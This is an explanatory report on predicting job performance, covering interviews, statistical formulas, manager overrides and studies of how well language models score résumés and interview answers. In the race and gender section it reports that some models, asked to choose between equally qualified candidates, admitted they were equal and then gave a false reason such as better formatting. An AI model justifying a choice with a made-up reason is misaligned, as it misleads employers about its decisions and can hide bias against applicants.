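In 1971, Robyn Dawes studied a four-person committee that admitted graduate students. He worked out the weights that best described the committee's ratings and applied them to every applicant. Highhouse reports that the resulting scores correlated at 0.25 with the students' later success, compared with 0.19 for the committee's ratings and 0.01 for the part of those ratings that the model did not capture. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.19 is weak evidence on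 its own. But according to Kuncel and colleagues, models of judges have consistently outperformed the judges.

Judges also weight candidates' traits poorly. In a 2005 study that Highhouse co-wrote, retail managers rating hypothetical applicants gave extraversion more weight than mental ability when an unstructured interview had measured extraversion and a written test had measured ability. They gave ability more weight when the interview had measured ability and the test had measured extraversion.

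### Interviews with random answers

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested whether interviewers would notice if an interview contained no information. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade point average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's earlier average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor. Most also made a prediction for a second student they had not interviewed.

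One group of interviewers could ask anything. The other two could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In one of these two groups, the interviewee began answering by a secret rule after a break halfway through. The interviewee said yes if the question's last two words began with letters from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise, regardless of the truth.

The interviews went much as usual. Afterward, interviewers rated on a four-point scale how much they agreed that they had learned something valuable for their prediction. The average was 3.31 among those who had heard random answers and 3.00 among those who had heard honest answers to the same kind of question, a difference that could be due to chance.

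Predictions made after an interview correlated at 0.31 with the students' actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. The interviewers had each student's earlier average and would have reached 0.65 by simply repeating it.

A second study, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews, again found false confidence but didn't find that interviews made predictions worse. The viewers found random interviews as informative as honest ones. Even when the researchers told them that half of the interviews were random, they judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be honest. But their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (a correlation of 0.28) and without one (0.26), and earlier grades predicted less well for this set of students. The two studies used only 15 semester averages between them, so a few unusual students could change the correlations considerably.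 In these experiments, the evidence that interviewers can't tell when they have learned nothing is stronger than the evidence that interviews usually reduce accuracy.

In a third study, 57% of 169 students thought that a random interview would help them predict more accurately than no interview at all.

Dana and colleagues also describe a natural experiment. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a Houston medical school to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews with faculty members. By the end of their first year of postgraduate training, these students did not differ meaningfully from the other students in dropout, academic performance, clinical performance or honours.

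### The errors interviewers make

Interviewers often disagree about the same candidate when interviews are unstructured. Highhouse cites a 1995 meta-analysis by Conway, Jako and Goodman, which found so little agreement that the ratings could explain at most 10% of the variance in job performance. This would limit validity to about 0.32 even if performance were measured perfectly. According to Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, an interviewer's good mood also raises ratings of candidates with poor or ambiguous qualifications, but not of highly qualified ones.

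A halo effect occurs when one impression affects ratings of unrelated qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two filmed interviews with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. Students who saw him act warmly liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent more than students who saw him act coldly, although these were the same in both films. An interviewer who likes a candidate may likewise overrate the candidate's technical answers, so ratings of five qualities may contain little more information than a single rating.

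Interviewers can also give too much weight to early information. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) warn that people form impressions very quickly, so small talk may shape an interviewer's view before the first question about the job.

Because of contrast effects, an average applicant looks better after two weak candidates than after two strong ones. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, studied more than 9,000 MBA admissions interviews. When an interviewer's earlier scores that day averaged one point higher, the next applicant's score was about a tenth of a point lower. This effect is small, but it could decide a close case.

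Irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones on people's judgments, an effect psychologists call dilution. Dana and colleagues trace the finding to 1981 experiments that used snippets of interviews, in which people relied less on good information when it came with details they considered uninformative. Unstructured interviews supply many such details.

Interviewers also favour people who resemble them. The sociologist Lauren Rivera found in a case study of elite professional firms that shared leisure activities were one of the most important determinants of who got hired. Colleagues who share a hobby may get on better, but an interviewer can easily mistake an enjoyable conversation about sailing for evidence of competence.

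Recruiters can misjudge candidates before meeting them. In *Recruiters' Inferences of Applicant Personality Based on Resume Screening*, Cole, Feild and colleagues (2009) found that recruiters who inferred personality from résumés agreed poorly with one another and with the applicants' own test results. These inferences still affected how employable the recruiters thought the applicants were. A language model that reads résumés could also rate candidates based on inaccurate inferences about their personality.

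Interviewers rarely find out how poorly their judgments predict. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on Highhouse's article, points out that managers get late and partial feedback on the people they hire and often none on those they reject. Managers probably assume that their rejections were correct.

### Standard questions and standard scoring

Structuring an interview means taking separate measures against these errors. Campion, Palmer and Campion listed 15 of them in 1997, seven about the interview's content and eight about its evaluation. Levashina and colleagues asked 30 experts to check this division, and the experts' ratings supported it for all but one measure. They placed that measure, controlling other information about the candidate, slightly closer to evaluation. Levashina and colleagues also counted how many of 104 structured interviews in research from 1997 to 2010 used each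 measure.

| Component | Part of the interview | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Better types of question, such as questions about past behaviour | Questions | 78% |
| Same questions for every applicant | Questions | 74% |
| Questions based on a job analysis | Questions | 71% |
| Limits on prompts and follow-up questions | Questions | 27% |
| Longer interview or more questions | Questions | 19% |
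| Control of other information about the applicant | Questions | 17% |
| No questions from the applicant until afterwards | Questions | 6% |
| A rating for each answer, or several scales | Scoring | 71% |
| Rating scales with a description of each level | Scoring | 66% |
| Interviewer training | Scoring | 52% |
| More than one interviewer | Scoring | 45% |
| Detailed notes | Scoring | 19% |
| Same interviewers for every applicant | Scoring | 13% |
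| Ratings combined by a formula | Scoring | 11% |
| No discussion of applicants between interviews | Scoring | 4% |

Asking every candidate the same questions gives interviewers comparable evidence and stops them from choosing follow-up questions that confirm a first impression. Dana and colleagues describe a panel that thought a candidate had arrived 25 minutes late and admired her composure. She believed she was early, but nobody asked a question that would have revealed this.

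Standard scoring sets how interviewers evaluate the evidence. Rating each answer separately should limit halo effects, and comparing answers with written descriptions instead of with the previous candidate's should limit contrast effects. Combining the ratings with a formula removes inconsistency in the final step.

An employer can easily standardise interview questions without standardising how answers are evaluated, or the reverse. Chapman and Zweig (2005) surveyed 592 interviewers and 812 interviewees and found that consistent questioning and standardised evaluation were separate dimensions of practice. For example, an interviewer might ask everyone the same ten questions and then decide by gut feeling.

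The table suggests that even researchers often structure interviews only partly. Only 11% of the interviews used a formula to combine ratings, although the comparisons of experts and formulas strongly support using one. Some articles may have left out details, so the true share could be higher. The typical interview used about six of the 15 components, and Levashina and colleagues leave open whether six are enough and what each additional one adds.

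### Managers who overrode a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that gave hiring managers applicants' results on an online test but let the managers ignore them. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms were filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The data cover about 266,000 hires, of whom 91,000 joined after the firms introduced the test.

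The criterion was how long people stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better test colour went unhired. Managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If managers made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Instead, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

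Some firms passed over an applicant and then hired that person in a later month, so the applicant could be compared more directly with the one the manager had chosen first. When managers had first chosen a red applicant, the yellow applicants they passed over stayed about 12% longer than the red one, and the green applicants stayed about 14% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

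Even if the managers were looking for productive workers rather than loyal ones, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions improved output per hour, which they had figures on for about a quarter of the hires. The estimates are imprecise, so they don't show that exceptions reduced output either.

The study did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test. Its data also do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which green applicants had turned the job down. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this explanation is less likely. The result may not extend to skilled jobs, since Hoffman and colleagues cite other studies in which managers' and reviewers' judgments added useful information in high-skilled work.

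### The case for expert judgment

Defenders of expert judgment often point to rare but decisive facts. In Meehl's example, a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema leaves out the fact that the person has just broken a leg. In hiring, an interviewer might discover that the candidate with the best scores can't work the night shift.

Meehl replied that if experts were good at spotting such facts, they would predict better than formulas, and they don't. Dana and colleagues object that this reply treats all errors as equally important. A hospital might accept several mediocre hires to avoid one dangerous one, and a correlation across all candidates is little evidence of whether interviewers can help it do so. But Dana and colleagues doubt that interviewers can help, since people who find a coherent story in random answers will also raise false alarms.

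Highhouse replies that decisive facts add almost nothing to prediction in practice, as in Dawes's study of the admissions committee, because people treat too many facts as decisive. A vivid story about one candidate distracts them from duller but better evidence. Employers can also measure many of these facts systematically, for example by asking every applicant about the night shift if it matters for the job.

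Other defenders argue that an expert sees how a candidate's traits work together, or whether the person fits the organisation. Highhouse answers that people cannot weigh many traits in light of one another in their heads, and that researchers have struggled to find combinations of traits that predict more than the separate traits do. Highhouse also suggests that fit appeals to employers partly because it is hard to check, so nobody has to face how often the judgment is wrong. The evidence against experts is weaker on fit, because few studies measure it as an outcome. An employer that cares about fit could define it and have interviewers rate it separately, which would at least make it possible to test.

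Kuncel and colleagues say that experts can set a formula's weights in advance, from published research or their own knowledge of the job. This is their reply to some employers' worry that they hire too few people to build a formula, or that their jobs change too fast. Simple formulas still predict well when the weights are somewhat wrong.

The most serious practical objection to formulas is that managers don't want them. In a survey of 206 HR professionals that Highhouse describes, more than three times as many agreed as disagreed that tests are an effective way to evaluate candidates. By a similar margin, they also thought they could learn more from an informal chat. Highhouse attributes this to the false beliefs that near-perfect prediction is possible and that experience makes people good at it. Studies of clinicians, judges, parole boards and admissions committees have found that experience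 does not improve their predictions of behaviour.

A valid test can't improve hiring if managers ignore it. One way to get managers to accept a test is to give them some choice. In *The illusion of validity*, people who wrote their own interview questions overrated them, and the more effort they put in, the more valid they thought the questions were. They viewed structured questions more favourably when they could choose some from a prepared list.

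Kuncel and colleagues likewise favour compromises over a ban on judgment. An employer could use a formula to narrow the pool to a few finalists and let managers choose among them, or start from the formula's score and allow only limited adjustments. They also suggest that managers write down their reason whenever they depart from the score. The employer could then track how the people hired for those reasons perform, and find out whether its managers know something that the formula leaves out.

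## Do language models' scores predict how candidates perform on the job?

A formula for combining ratings works well only if the ratings themselves are good. A language model can rate any text in seconds. Researchers have tested such ratings in four ways, which differ greatly in what they can show.

The easiest way to test a model's scores is to compare them with human raters' scores. Another is to check whether the model favours the candidates whom employers went on to interview or hire. Castleman and colleagues tested whether models recognise a plainly better résumé. The most informative test compares scores with people's later performance at work, and only this test gives a validity coefficient. Most studies of later performance used models that developers had trained for the purpose. Studies of general models that an employer only has to prompt have mostly used the easier tests.

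### Agreement with human raters

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of generative AI and the labour market, used Meta's general-purpose model Llama 4 Maverick to score written proposals for advertised jobs. The model gave each proposal a 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine set questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post, understood how complex the task was, and mentioned the skills it required. The model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

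*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, an undated working paper by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, found similar agreement for interview answers. A chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about their past behaviour, three for each of five personality traits. Three trained people and a prompted model, Llama 3.1, then rated the typed answers on the same five-point scales with written descriptions. The model's and the people's scores for the same trait correlated on average at 0.68 among students and 0.73 among working adults.

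High agreement with interviewers is still weak evidence that a model's scores predict performance. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.70 with interviewers' ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.30 with later performance. If the differences between the scores and the ratings are random, the scores will correlate with performance at 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21. But the differences might also reflect something the interviewers missed, or new mistakes by the model. Given only the 0.70 and the 0.30, the scores' correlation with performance could in principle be anywhere between −0.47 and 0.89.

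Errors in the human ratings also distort the test. Random errors limit how high the correlation can be. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.60, a model that judged the same quality perfectly would correlate with either rater at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.60). Raters can also make systematic errors. If they are too generous to fluent writers, a model with the same bias will agree with them more closely than a model without it, so a high correlation can come from shared mistakes rather than accurate judgment.

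Structured interviews predict job performance about twice as well as unstructured ones. A model's agreement with trained raters who compare each answer with a written scale is therefore better evidence that its scores predict performance than agreement with recruiters' overall impressions.

### Agreement with past hiring decisions

Researchers can test a model against employers' records of whom they interviewed and hired. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024 to compare Match Score, a hiring product, with nine general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. All four authors worked for Eightfold, the company that sells Match Score.

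Every model received the same résumés, with names and contact details removed. The general models also received a prompt to judge the relevance of each candidate's experience, skills, seniority, job titles and education. A candidate counted as successful if the employer had invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them.

Anzenberg and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.50. Match Score reached 0.85, and the general models ranged from 0.74 to 0.77. Match Score also passed candidates from different racial groups at more even rates. With the cut-off at each model's median score, Match Score's lowest impact ratio for race was 0.957, while the general models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809.

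Eightfold was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. The test also favoured Match Score because Eightfold had trained it on earlier hiring data to predict the same kind of decision that the test used. If some of the recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before they decided, the comparison would favour it further. The result is decent evidence that training on hiring data helps a model predict recruiters' decisions, but it doesn't show that either kind of model finds better workers.

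*RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project by Sood, used a harder version of the same task. Professional recruiters had already selected all 1,594 candidates for 18 jobs at startups, and the employers interviewed 31% of them. Sood gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each candidate's résumé and the job description and asked it to score the candidate. On 470 candidates held back for testing, its AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.545 for a set of keyword rules. Simpler measures of word overlap did no better than guessing.

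The AUC rose to 0.660 when the model also had a transcript of the hiring manager describing the ideal candidate, and to 0.685 when it could also look up similar candidates whom the employer had accepted. With 470 candidates, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the smaller differences may be chance. The extra material helped the model anticipate a particular manager's preferences. These figures don't measure whether those preferences lead to good hires, and Sood does not claim that the employers' decisions were optimal or unbiased.

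Another flaw in using past decisions as a standard is that the employer never learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. A model therefore scores lower when it recommends a good candidate whom the recruiter overlooked. If a model had recommended the 50 rejected applicants whom the Houston medical school later had to admit, it would have scored badly against the school's original decisions, although those applicants did as well as the other students.

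Sood also tried 26 invented résumés, each with a range of scores that a sensible reader should give it. Some of these candidates lacked an essential requirement, and seven of the résumés contained tricks meant to fool the software, such as keyword stuffing. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.2 rejected all seven and reached an AUC of 0.954. The gap between 0.954 and 0.620 is a reason to be cautious about tests with clear right answers, because a model can recognise obvious differences between candidates and still be poor at telling apart the plausible ones an employer has to choose between. Inconsistent decisions by employers may also explain part of the gap, because nobody can predict them well.

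### Recognition of a plainly better résumé

Castleman and colleagues generated résumés with known differences in qualifications, so they didn't need human judgments of which candidate was stronger. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse, a hiring platform, and used language models to split each one into required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a base résumé that met all the requirements and none of the preferences. It created stronger candidates by adding one to three preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing one to three required qualifications.

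The stronger candidate in each pair therefore has everything relevant that the other has, and something more. This avoids arguments over whether, say, a master's degree outweighs two extra years of experience. However, most real hiring choices involve such trade-offs.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a separate set of résumés, in case models favour their own writing. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand, removed four with minor errors, and filtered out pairs that differed only trivially. Nine models then compared the pairs, with the two résumés in random order, and could pick either candidate or decline to choose. Neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently better on the résumés it had written.

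The table gives the share of pairs in which each model picked the stronger candidate. In the first three columns of results, the lower figure is for résumés Claude wrote and the higher for those Gemini wrote. The last two columns cover software engineering jobs only and average the results for one, two and three differences.

| Model | Three differences | Two differences | One difference | Generated résumés, software | Real résumés, software |
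|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96–0.99 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95–0.99 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
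| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73–0.81 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86–0.97 | 0.74–0.90 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76–0.88 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

With three differences, most models were right at least 95% of the time. With one difference, they were right between 44% and 93% of the time, and larger and newer models generally did better. Castleman and colleagues consider the one-difference results the most important because they expect many applicants for a competitive job to be nearly equal.

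The low figures make the models look worse than they are, because Castleman and colleagues count a refusal to choose as an error. Refusals made up 93% of the typical model's errors. Llama 3.3 70B was right in fewer than half of the closest pairs, but only 6% of its errors overall were choices of the weaker candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 made errors in about a tenth of the closest pairs. If its usual mix of errors held there, it chose the weaker candidate in fewer than one in a hundred of those pairs. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, since 65% of its errors were choices of the weaker candidate.

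An employer can pass undecided cases to a person, at some cost. A product that has to rank every applicant doesn't have that option.

When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, accuracy fell by 0.09 on average and refusals rose. The drop was much larger for some models than others, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better on the real résumés than on the generated ones. In a wider set of occupations, with advertisements from LinkedIn and Indeed, accuracy was 0.06 lower on average. Models were a little better at detecting differences in education (0.85) than in soft skills such as curiosity (0.81).

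#### Race and gender

To test for bias, Castleman and colleagues reworded a base résumé without changing its qualifications, then gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. Some signals were names, while others were more explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular demographic group. A sound screener should decline to choose between two equally qualified candidates.

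Most models chose between equal candidates in more than 10% of pairs, and they did so more often when the signals were explicit. In software engineering, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 99% of pairs and GPT-5 in 98%, whereas Gemma 3 did so in 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Some models acknowledged that the candidates were equal and then gave a false reason for their choice, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar.

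When the signals were explicit, the models wrongly preferred White men at a rate of 0.14, compared with an average of 0.24 for Black men, Black women and White women. When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose, White men again had the lowest selection rates, though GPT-5 showed negligible differences and the pattern weakened or reversed for a German-speaking sales job. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected for the opposite bias found in earlier studies. When one candidate in a pair was better qualified, the models had similar error rates for all four groups.

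#### What the test leaves out

GPT-5's 0.94 for "criterion validity" in this sense is not a correlation with job performance, so it cannot be compared with the 0.42 for structured interviews and does not mean that GPT-5 predicts performance better than an interviewer does.

The test treats the criteria in the job advertisement as correct. If the advertisement lists five years of experience as preferred, the candidate with that experience is the right answer, even though years of experience barely predict performance. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a model that doesn't notice when a candidate lacks a requirement will also miss this when the requirement matters for the job.

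The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, since the newer models in the study did much better than the older ones. But fewer errors would not show whether the qualifications predict job performance.

### Trained models and later performance

The most detailed evidence with real outcomes comes from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a 2024 paper by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues on recorded video interviews. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which sells the assessments.

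The researchers defined 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, and wrote five-point scales that describe weak, middling and strong answers. They hired and trained 30 people to rate real applicants' recorded answers, with at least two raters for each answer. Software transcribed the answers and turned them into thousands of numbers, including indicators of whether particular words appeared and 768 numbers from RoBERTa, an early language model that represents words in context. A statistical procedure found the weights for these numbers that best reproduced the human ratings, with a penalty for weights that produced large gaps between demographic groups.

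The model's scores correlated at 0.66 with the average human rating on answers held back from training. The researchers then used the models, without further training, to score people at five organisations.

| Job | Criterion | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call centre | Revenue relative to marketing cost | 228 | 0.27 |
| Retail, call centre | Mix of supervisor evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | 0.23 |
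| Insurance customer service, call centre | Customer satisfaction | 259 | 0.26 |
| Factory maintenance | Supervisor's rating after three months | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Supervisor's rating after three months | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is 0.24 across 1,124 people. At that level, if two candidates were picked at random, the one with the higher score would be the better worker about 58% of the time. The sampling error is roughly 0.06 either way, so the true correlation is very unlikely to be zero.

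Liff and colleagues made no statistical corrections, because they knew too little about how the employers had used the scores alongside other methods. Their correlation of 0.24 should therefore be compared with the uncorrected correlation for structured interviews rated by people, which Sackett and colleagues put at 0.32. If all five criteria were as unreliable as ordinary supervisor ratings, correcting for this unreliability would raise 0.24 to about 0.31, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews.

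The design is stronger than most. In four of the five organisations, people took the interview before the employer measured their performance. In the fifth, the insurance customer service sample with the satisfaction survey, the researchers tested current employees. The criteria included revenue and customers' opinions as well as supervisors' ratings. The model was trained only to reproduce ratings, without data on any of these outcomes, which suggests that a model that agrees with well-trained raters can also predict job performance to some degree.

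But four of the five samples were call-centre workers, and speaking well is much of their job. The model's scores for different competencies also overlapped heavily. Its communication score correlated on average at 0.74 with its scores for the other competencies, but at only 0.66 with human ratings of communication. The model may have predicted performance in call centres mainly by measuring how clearly people talk, and if so it would probably do worse for jobs that require little talking. Nobody rated the same candidates' answers by hand, so the study can't show whether the model predicted performance better or worse than people would have.

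*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies of trained models in working selection systems. Sixteen of its 24 authors worked for companies, including seven at Amazon and six at the assessment firms Modern Hire and DDI.

Four of the six studies concern later performance. In one, several algorithms scored written answers to assessment exercises at least as reliably and validly as people did. In another, adding machine-scored answers to open questions made an existing set of tests slightly more valid, with little increase in adverse impact. In a third, scores for spoken answers in a job simulation also improved prediction. According to Campion, these three studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings of managers and technical professionals. The fourth study trained a model on data from warehouse workers to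 predict productivity and turnover at once.

Koenig and colleagues also tested whether a trained model can score answers to a question it has never seen. Using 7,017 answers about providing exceptional service from applicants to more than 50 organisations, they found that it can, especially under certain conditions. They compared the model's scores with experts' ratings, so the study doesn't show whether the scores predict job performance. The result matters to employers because they have to replace questions once applicants learn them, and retraining a model each time is slow and expensive.

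Campion also co-wrote a 2024 study in which a trained model scored candidates' own written accounts of their experience in job applications, with performance in training as the outcome. According to Campion's review, the scores captured skills that other measures had missed, and they improved prediction while reducing adverse impact. Sylvara and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that such scores can improve prediction beyond ability tests. That is hard to do for training performance, which ability tests predict particularly well.

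In the studies by Liff, Koenig and their colleagues, many authors work for companies that sell or use such tools. This doesn't make the results wrong, and only companies with large hiring operations have this much data. But a vendor is more likely to publish a study of a product that works than one that failed, so the average published correlation may be too high.

### Prompted models and performance

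The evidence for prompted models is much more limited. Sylvara and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's personality scores with six outcomes, but the participants reported all six themselves, in the same study. For job performance, participants rated their agreement with three statements such as "I am very competent at what I do". No supervisors rated their performance, and the researchers did not follow them over time.

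Among the 130 students, the correlations between the model's five trait scores and self-rated performance ranged from 0.08 to 0.14, and all of them could be due to chance. Among the 88 working adults, they ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and only the correlation for agreeableness was clearly above zero. The human raters, who read the same answers, did about as well, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.18 among students and from 0.01 to 0.37 among working adults.

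The model was slightly better at predicting how often people said they helped colleagues and did other work beyond their duties. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 among students and from −0.15 to 0.32 among working adults. In both groups, adding the model's agreeableness scores improved predictions based on a personality questionnaire, explaining another 4% of the variation among students and 8% among adults. None of the model's scores reliably improved the questionnaire's predictions of self-rated performance. Sylvara and colleagues ran 30 such analyses for each group, so a few positive results could arise by chance.

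Self-reported job performance is a poor criterion because people who describe themselves as conscientious on a questionnaire also tend to describe themselves as good at their jobs. These two self-descriptions correlated at 0.54 among students and 0.60 among adults. The participants also had no job at stake and typed only 48 words per answer on average, compared with 166 in similar spoken interviews conducted by people. With fuller answers and a better criterion, a prompted model might therefore do better than these weak correlations suggest.

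Couvillion's (2025) doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, compared trained models with a prompted language model. Couvillion trained the models on data from 636 full-time employees recruited through the online platform Prolific. The trained models and the language model then scored the workplace competencies of 103 full-time employees in part-time MBA classes in China. The language model received four kinds of prompt, with or without worked examples and with or without an instruction to reason step by step.

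The prompted scores matched other measures of the same competency more closely than the trained scores did, and they better distinguished one competency from another. They also had higher incremental criterion-related validity, meaning that adding them to other measures improved the prediction of some outcome more. The public abstract does not identify the outcome or report any correlations, and the full text is under embargo until December 2030.

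Couvillion's result challenges the assumption that training always helps, but it may reflect the trained models' disadvantage as much as the language model's strength. Liff and colleagues warn that a model can lose validity when the people it scores differ from the people it learned from, and online recruits and MBA students in China may differ considerably. A prompted model isn't fitted to a small training sample. With only 103 people, though, the margin of error for any single correlation is about ±0.20.

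None of these studies correlates a prompted model's résumé scores with the candidates' later job performance. The case for screening résumés with prompted models depends on the models' agreement with recruiters and on tests like that of Castleman and colleagues.

### How far the favourable evidence reaches

Campion concludes that machine learning already has enough scientific support for employers to use it in selection. This conclusion is reasonable, with some qualifications, for models that developers have trained and tested on outcomes.

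Few studies have tested whether language models' scores predict how candidates perform on the job. Many of the nearly 20 studies that Campion counts examine agreement with raters, personality questionnaires or job analysis. The review's table of main findings lists only four articles that relate scores to performance or turnover: the 2019 study of schoolteachers, the articles by Koenig and by Liff and their colleagues, and the 2024 study that Campion co-wrote. Koenig's article contains several studies, so there are more than four separate tests.

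How good 0.24 is also depends on the comparison. Campion's benchmark is ability tests, at about 0.20 before correction, and by that standard 0.24 is a good result. It is less impressive beside the 0.32 for structured interviews rated by people, and an employer who already runs good structured interviews might lose some accuracy by replacing the raters with software. An employer who can't interview everyone would more likely rely on a quick look at a résumé, and a structured video interview scored by software could easily be better than that.

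Campion also goes too far in describing machine learning as incapable of subjectivity and bias. A program applies the same weights to everyone, which removes one source of error, but it also learns any errors in the human ratings used to train it. That is why Liff and colleagues spent so much effort training their raters.

Campion's conclusion may well extend to prompted models. HireVue's model learned from ratings rather than outcomes, but its scores still predicted outcomes. Llama 3.1 matched trained raters about as closely (0.68 to 0.73) as HireVue's model did (0.66), without any training on their ratings. If a prompted model scores answers to the same kind of structured questions, on equally careful scales, its scores would plausibly predict performance about as well.

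But the two agreement figures come from different people, questions and raters, and two models can match the same ratings equally well while making different errors. As the example with 0.70 and 0.30 shows, close agreement is compatible with a wide range of validities. A correlation of around 0.2 is a fair guess for prompted scores of structured answers until somebody compares such scores with later performance.

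Applicants' own use of language models adds to the uncertainty about both trained and prompted models. Campion warns that any written information from candidates may now contain AI-generated text, and that unsupervised remote assessments may be open to cheating. Liff and colleagues presented parts of their work in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when few candidates could have had such help. If most applicants now submit polished answers, wording may be a weaker guide to how they differ, and correlations from older data may be too high for current applicants.

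The argument by analogy is much weaker for résumés. The trained models in Campion's review mostly worked with answers to set questions or detailed accounts of past work, and their developers could check the scores against careful ratings or real outcomes. A recruiter who pastes an ordinary résumé into a general model has less informative text and no such check. The model may well match the résumé to the advertisement more accurately than a hurried recruiter would, but how much that improves hiring depends on whether the advertisement lists the right requirements.

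## Do language models make the rating errors that human evaluators make?

Human interviewers judge inconsistently, react to irrelevant details, let one impression colour unrelated ratings, and favour people who resemble them. Language models also give the same candidate different scores on different runs, react to how a résumé is written, and favour text that a language model wrote. A model that scores each candidate in a separate request avoids the contrast effect, where the previous candidate influences the next one's rating, because it never sees the previous candidate. If it sees several candidates at once, their order can affect its judgments, depending on the answer format. If many employers use the same model, the same person can be wrongly rejected by all of them, a problem that individual recruiters don't cause.

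### Different scores for the same answer

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) audited nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and was given a question and a software engineer's written answer. It had to return feedback and one of five ratings: No Hire, Leaning No Hire, Leaning Hire, Hire or Strong Hire. Each model rated the same answer 10 to 50 times, with randomness set as low as possible. The nine models produced 4,600 ratings.

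The audit measured repeatability, the reliability of a model's ratings across runs. Its statistic is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than changes between runs. The last column below shows how much each model's average rating varied from answer to answer, as a standard deviation on the five-point scale.

| Model | Repeatability | Spread across answers |
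|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The audit's text says that only one model exceeded 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but its own figures show three.

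Low repeatability reduces validity in the same way that inconsistency reduces a human judge's accuracy. If the differences between runs are random:

validity of one run = validity of a perfectly repeatable score × √repeatability

The square root of a repeatability of 0.34 is 0.58, so a single run has only 58% of the validity of a perfectly repeatable score. If the perfectly repeatable score correlated at 0.40 with job performance, a single run would correlate at 0.23.

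An employer can recover much of this loss by running the model several times and averaging the scores. For k runs:

repeatability of the average = k × repeatability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × repeatability)

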